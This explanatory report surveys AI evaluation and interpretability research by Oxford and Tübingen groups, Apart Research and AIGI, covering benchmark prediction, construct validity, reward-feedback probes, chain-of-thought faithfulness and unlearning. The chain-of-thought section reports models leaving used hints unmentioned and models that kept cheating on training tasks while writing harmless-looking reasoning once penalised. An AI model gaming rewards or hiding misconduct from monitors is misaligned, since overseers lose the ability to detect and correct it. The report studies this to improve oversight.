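A month later, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provided the main counter-evidence, though it was not written as a reply. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a category depends much less on the category's frequency than a conventional classifier's does, and that this dependence weakens as the training data grows. They attribute CLIP's robustness to how it is trained. A conventional classifier compares each picture with all its categories at every step, so common categories crowd out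 rare ones. CLIP only has to tell apart the captions in the current batch, which leaves out many of the common categories. When Wen and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on a random subset of categories at each step, it became about as robust as a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

The two results are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over concepts of similar frequency before drawing their trend, which hides the scatter between individual concepts. Average performance can rise steadily with frequency even if frequency poorly predicts performance on any one concept. Wen and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that the need for data is fixed, since the training method and the amount of other data both change it.

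The study measured how well models recognize, retrieve and generate images. It didn't test reasoning, so it can't support the conclusion of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, which took the paper to imply that artificial general intelligence is unlikely without major algorithmic breakthroughs. The more useful lesson for safety is that a good score on common concepts is weak evidence about rare ones, which matters because dangerous situations are often rare.

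### Successors in Tübingen and elsewhere

The most direct successor to Sort & Search is *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025), a Tübingen project. Prabhu, Udandarao, Albanie and Bethge co-wrote it, but Torr and Bibi did not. Prabhu by then listed Tübingen as his university, so ONEBench doesn't count as joint work with TVG.

ONEBench extends the idea of a growing pool to language models and to models that handle both text and images. A biochemist could enter "immunology" and get a ranking of models based only on the relevant questions. However, the pool mixes incompatible scores, and different models have answered different questions. Ghosh and colleagues therefore rank the models that have attempted each test item, then combine these rankings like votes.

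To combine the votes, they give each model a strength and assume that its chance of coming first on an item is its strength divided by the total for all the models present. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the strongest model comes first half the time. If it does, the second model beats the third two times in three, so the probability of that full order is 1/3. They then find the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. The resulting rankings stayed close to those of four established leaderboards even with 95% of the results missing, which would make testing up to 20 times cheaper.

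The leaderboards rank models by average scores, which is the practice ONEBench is meant to replace, but Ghosh and colleagues note that real data offers no better standard for comparison. The bigger drawback for safety is that a ranking discards absolute performance, so it can't show whether even the top-ranked model is good enough to deploy.

Later methods with no evident link to TVG choose the test items differently. *DISCO*, from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, selects those on which earlier models disagreed most. In the invented table, it would start with E, which two models got right and two got wrong. Sort & Search used two of its four tests on B and H, on which the earlier models all agreed. *DISCO* predicted scores on MMLU and three other language benchmarks more accurately than earlier methods. One intended use is to test the many intermediate versions that a training run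 produces (the language model OLMo 2 32B has 753 public ones), so that developers notice when a model's behaviour drifts.

Later work also addresses new models that don't resemble old ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 recent reasoning models, using only the results of models released before each one and one, five or ten of the new model's own results. Those few results improved the predictions more than adding further old models did. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes another requirement of Sort & Search, that the earlier models all answered the same questions.

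### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

All these methods reproduce the result of an existing test with fewer resources, so they share any faults in the test. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues looked for such faults in 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Emde, who led the work on domain certification, is among the paper's more than 40 authors, as are Torr and Bibi, but Bethge, Albanie, Prabhu and Udandarao are not. The corresponding authors are at the Oxford Internet Institute, a separate department, so the review is an Oxford project in which TVG took part, not a product of the Tübingen partnership.

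Its subject is construct validity, how far a score is evidence of what the test is supposed to measure. A team of 29 experts read the papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Over a quarter relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to obtain, which can distort results. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so they reveal little about how a model copes with large ones.

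The percentages are approximate because many of the questions called for judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any one figure could therefore be off, but hardly by enough to change the general picture.

The review's advice also conflicts somewhat with the design of the lifelong benchmarks that Torr and Bibi had worked on a year earlier. Bean and colleagues prefer new data to reused data, and argue that a small, carefully sampled test can be more valid than a large one and use fewer resources. Lifelong-CIFAR10 and Lifelong-ImageNet are very large collections of reused data. They suit experiments on the resources needed for testing, but their size alone is not a reason to trust them as measures of a model's visual ability.

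This review bears more directly on safety than the rest of the evaluation work. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, and Bean and colleagues single these out for often testing contested ideas such as "harmlessness". A developer could report progress on such a test even if people disagreed about what had improved. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks that would help. Scores on different tests of the same quality should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different qualities. If a harmlessness score mostly follows general ability, a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable.

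## Interpretability and governance: Fazl Barez, Apart Research and the AI Governance Initiative

In his papers with Torr, Barez looked inside language models for the reasons behind their answers, which benchmark scores don't measure. Researchers at Apart Research produced the main early study while Barez was its co-director. After he moved to AIGI, he worked more on the practical question of how far developers and regulators can trust the methods they use to oversee a model.

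### How Apart Research produces papers

Apart Research is a remote-first organisation that finds people with technical skills and helps them become AI safety researchers. Participants start at weekend hackathons, where they have 48 hours to carry out a small project and write a report. Promising teams go on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the report into a research proposal. Apart then selects some of them for a fellowship of four to six months, with mentoring and computing time, in which they aim to produce a conference paper. The Studio opened in late 2024. In 2023 Apart ran 17 hackathons, according to its project page on the fundraising site Manifund, and the fellowship was the only follow-up programme.

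By November 2025, Apart Research counted 45 hackathons, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. Apart intends most people to leave early so that it can concentrate its support on the strongest projects. It also lists 30 people who found posts at more than 20 organisations. Apart deliberately recruits people who are already experienced, so it is hard to know how much of this to credit to its programmes. Luke Marks, the first author of the feedback study described below, estimated that the fellowship had advanced his career by one and a half to two years. He later became a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic.

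Apart's finances have been precarious. It warned in one appeal that it would have to disband its team without new money, according to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. It survived, and in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and more qualified applicants than it could support. It still depended on donations and was asking for $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three new posts.

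Barez later became an adviser to Apart, a role that the Oxford Martin School now also lists among his former posts.

### What human feedback teaches a model

The clearest product of the link is a paper that Marks, Barez and others first released in October 2023 and presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Four of its seven authors listed Apart as their affiliation, Torr and Barez listed Oxford, and David Krueger listed Cambridge. Barez also worked for Apart at the time, so the listed affiliations understate Apart's share. Apart hosts the paper's code.

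Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A model can earn good ratings without learning what the raters cared about. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, it may learn to be wordy. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to detect such mismatches from a model's internal activity.

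They needed a case in which they knew exactly what the feedback rewarded. They therefore trained three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and they calculated the reward from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive):

reward = (sum of the word ratings) / 5, limited to between −10 and 10.

"Great" has a rating of 3.1, so it adds 0.62 to the reward. A model that learned the feedback accurately should treat "great" as better than "good", and "good" as better than "weak", by roughly the amounts in the list.

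Marks and colleagues then picked the five layers of each model that training had changed most. A layer's raw activity is hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activity out of a few features from a learned dictionary. For activity x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Wᵀf,

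where f lists how strongly each feature is present, ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α · Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. α, usually 0.001 here, sets the balance between the two terms. Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each layer, because a feature that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

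Next they built a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts how much reward the rebuilt activity implies. They trained it on sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance in activity between "great" and "okay" gave a positive score for "great", and the distance between "awful" and "okay" gave a negative score for "awful". They could then compare the probe's predictions for many words with the VADER ratings.

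The match was poor. Marks and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best result was 0.093, for the model Pythia-160m, which means about 55% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. They describe this correlation as high, but its p-value of 0.014 shows only that it is unlikely to be pure luck. Tau for the other two models was 0.042 and 0.023, neither statistically significant. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One failure was "precious", which is rated 2.7 but got a prediction of −0.81.

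A poor match could mean that the model had learned the feedback badly or that the probe had read the model badly, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Marks and colleagues found the predictions were worse for words that the model rarely produced, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

They also tested eight models trained on comparisons between answers, four to be helpful and harmless and four to be toxic. The probes only had to classify activity as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This accuracy may not show that the probes detected what the models had learned from feedback. The probes learned from harmful and harmless versions of the same texts, and a model may well represent that difference before it gets any feedback. For the toxic models the researchers swapped the labels, and accuracy hardly changed, so the probes could have succeeded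 by recognising harmful text, whatever the model had learned to prefer. Training the same probes on the original models would have tested this. The baseline in the film review experiment was a probe with random weights, which is much easier to beat.

As a final check, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature and decide whether it was relevant to the film review task. The relevant features were active two to five times as often as the average feature on inputs that the probe rated strongly positive. When they switched those features off, the average reward fell by 13% in Pythia-160m, by 5% in the smallest model and not at all in the third. The features therefore had some effect on behaviour in two of the models, but most of what those models had learned must be stored elsewhere or duplicated.

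Marks and colleagues acknowledged that sparse autoencoders sometimes find features that the model doesn't use, and that their method doesn't explain how features work together. Their lasting contribution is probably the question they posed, since later researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to related problems. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies them to the reward model, the network that supplies the ratings during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps the autoencoder fixed while tracking what training changes, which makes it easier to compare a model before and after training.

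The Torr Vision Group's publication list includes other interpretability papers by Barez and Torr from this period. They and Michael Lan found that a language model reuses some of the same internal components to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. They also worked with Clement Neo, an Apart co-author of the feedback study, and others to examine how models that handle both images and text process visual information.

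### The move to AIGI

In 2025 one AIGI researcher helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and another led a report on how countries could check each other's compliance with international AI agreements, according to AIGI's autumn newsletter (2025). AIGI also took on seven doctoral students in technical AI governance that year.

Barez joined as a senior postdoctoral research fellow and was a senior research fellow by November 2025. He taught AIGI's first course on AI safety and alignment in the engineering department. The TSG Lab, which he now runs with Trager, listed two research fellows, four graduate students and three research assistants in 2026. Because he has his own group, his recent work is no longer just part of Torr's.

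### Whether a chain of thought explains an answer

The best-known paper from Barez's time at AIGI is *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the reasoning text many models write before they answer is not enough to show how they reached the answer. Torr is not one of its 16 authors, who include Trager, Bibi and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as well as Lan and Neo from the earlier interpretability work.

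Barez and colleagues begin by defining a chain of thought as faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything that mattered to the answer. The text doesn't have to describe every internal operation, but it can't leave out a cause that a reader would need to know about.

They then claim that researchers do treat chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that had a chain of thought as their main topic, and used GPT-4o to classify them. It classified 24.4% as building a system around chains of thought and presenting this as making the system interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 papers in medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous vehicles. The prompt was leading, since it stated that chains of thought are not interpretable and that "some papers still" treat them as if they were. The researchers also classified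 100 of the papers by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 83%, and only 5% were false alarms. The overall figure of about a quarter is therefore rough but believable, though the figures for particular fields rest on very few papers.

The central premise is that chains of thought often leave out what actually determined the answer. Other researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice test so that the right answer was always in the same position. This changed the models' answers on later questions, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model may also correct an error without saying so, for example by calculating the long side of a triangle as 16 and then using the correct value,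 13, in the next step.

Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect this to persist. A transformer, the network behind current language models, carries out many computations in parallel, while text presents one step at a time. The model may also have several routes to the same result. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144 doesn't change the model's answer of 12. This is the weakest part of the argument, because most of the evidence comes from small models and easy problems. A model that has memorised the square root of 144 doesn't need to write down any steps, but it may need to for a long proof.

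They conclude from these premises that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. One check is to delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes. Another is to train a second model to recognise steps that had no influence. Researchers with full access to the model can also alter the internal activity linked to a step and observe the effect. Even a step that passes such tests may give only part of the story, because the tests don't rule out other influences on the answer.

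Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that the hint experiments treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, when any account of a parallel computation in a line of text has to leave things out. In some of the models they tested on multi-step questions, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed at least one other measure of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hints far more often when they could use more computation to answer. By contrast, Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran more than 9,000 tests with hints and found that models systematically underreport what influenced them.

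Much of this disagreement depends on what the text is for. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment needs all the important reasons, because a missing one could be dangerous. Someone who monitors a model for misconduct only needs the misconduct to show up in the text often enough. If a model mentions a hidden influence 25% of the time, and each case is independent, the chance of at least one mention in ten cases is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Incomplete text can therefore be very useful to a monitor. The calculation fails if the omissions are systematic, such as when a model leaves out the reasons that would reveal misconduct.

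There is evidence for both possibilities. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others, in which chains of thought revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. When the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the models kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking text. Reading chains of thought is a reasonable way to catch misconduct, especially on tasks too hard to do without writing, provided that developers don't train models to make the text look good. A harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The narrow conclusion Barez and colleagues draw holds up against the criticism, but their title is too sweeping. They themselves accept that on complex tasks the text may be part of the computation, and that researchers should judge its faithfulness task by task.

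### Removing dangerous knowledge

Six months earlier, Barez had led a review of machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something specific without harming its other abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) brought together more research groups than any other paper from these partnerships. Its 19 authors included Torr, Bibi and Trager from Oxford and Prabhu from Tübingen. Barez wrote most of it, Prabhu and Tingchen Fu contributed substantially to two sections, and Bibi gave technical feedback and helped with copyediting. The statement of contributions doesn't mention Torr or Trager. Torr had, however, published on unlearning with Prabhu and Shashwat Goel since 2022.

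A simple way to make a model unlearn something is to reverse ordinary training. Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so a developer can instead adjust the model to lower the probability of the text it should forget. This tends to damage unrelated abilities as well. Another method pushes the model's internal representation of the dangerous topic towards random noise.

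Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning suits privacy better than safety. If someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the company knows which records to remove. It can't list everything to remove for a dangerous capability, because a model can assemble that capability from harmless knowledge. A model that has unlearned particular software attacks may still be able to work them out from basic programming. Much of this knowledge also has good uses. Security staff need to know about the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and a model that has unlearned them may fail to detect them in the code it writes.

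Existing methods also tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. A small amount of further training can bring it back, even if the new training data is harmless and unrelated. Michelle Lo, Barez and Shay Cohen studied a version of this in 2024. They removed the neurons associated with a concept and retrained the models, and the concept quickly reappeared in other neurons. The problem matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. It also makes testing difficult, because a model that fails every question about a topic may be able to answer them after a few more training steps.

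Repeated unlearning causes a further problem because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be one safeguard among several but can't control capabilities by itself. Their case is strongest on relearning, where they cite several experiments. They give less support for some other warnings, such as that a model could respond to unlearning by developing new, harder-to-detect routes to dangerous chemicals.

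### Policy work with Torr

Barez and Torr worked together on policy before Barez was based at AIGI. In 2023 they were the first two of 27 authors listed on the Alan Turing Institute's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Aleksandar Petrov, who wrote papers on certification and language models with Torr and Bibi, was the third. The evidence was a national institute's response, so it can't be read as the position of Torr's group alone. In 2025 Barez and Torr co-wrote a paper on AI and authoritarianism. Torr has also done some policy work without Barez, including a joint response in 2024 to a United Nations interim report on governing AI.
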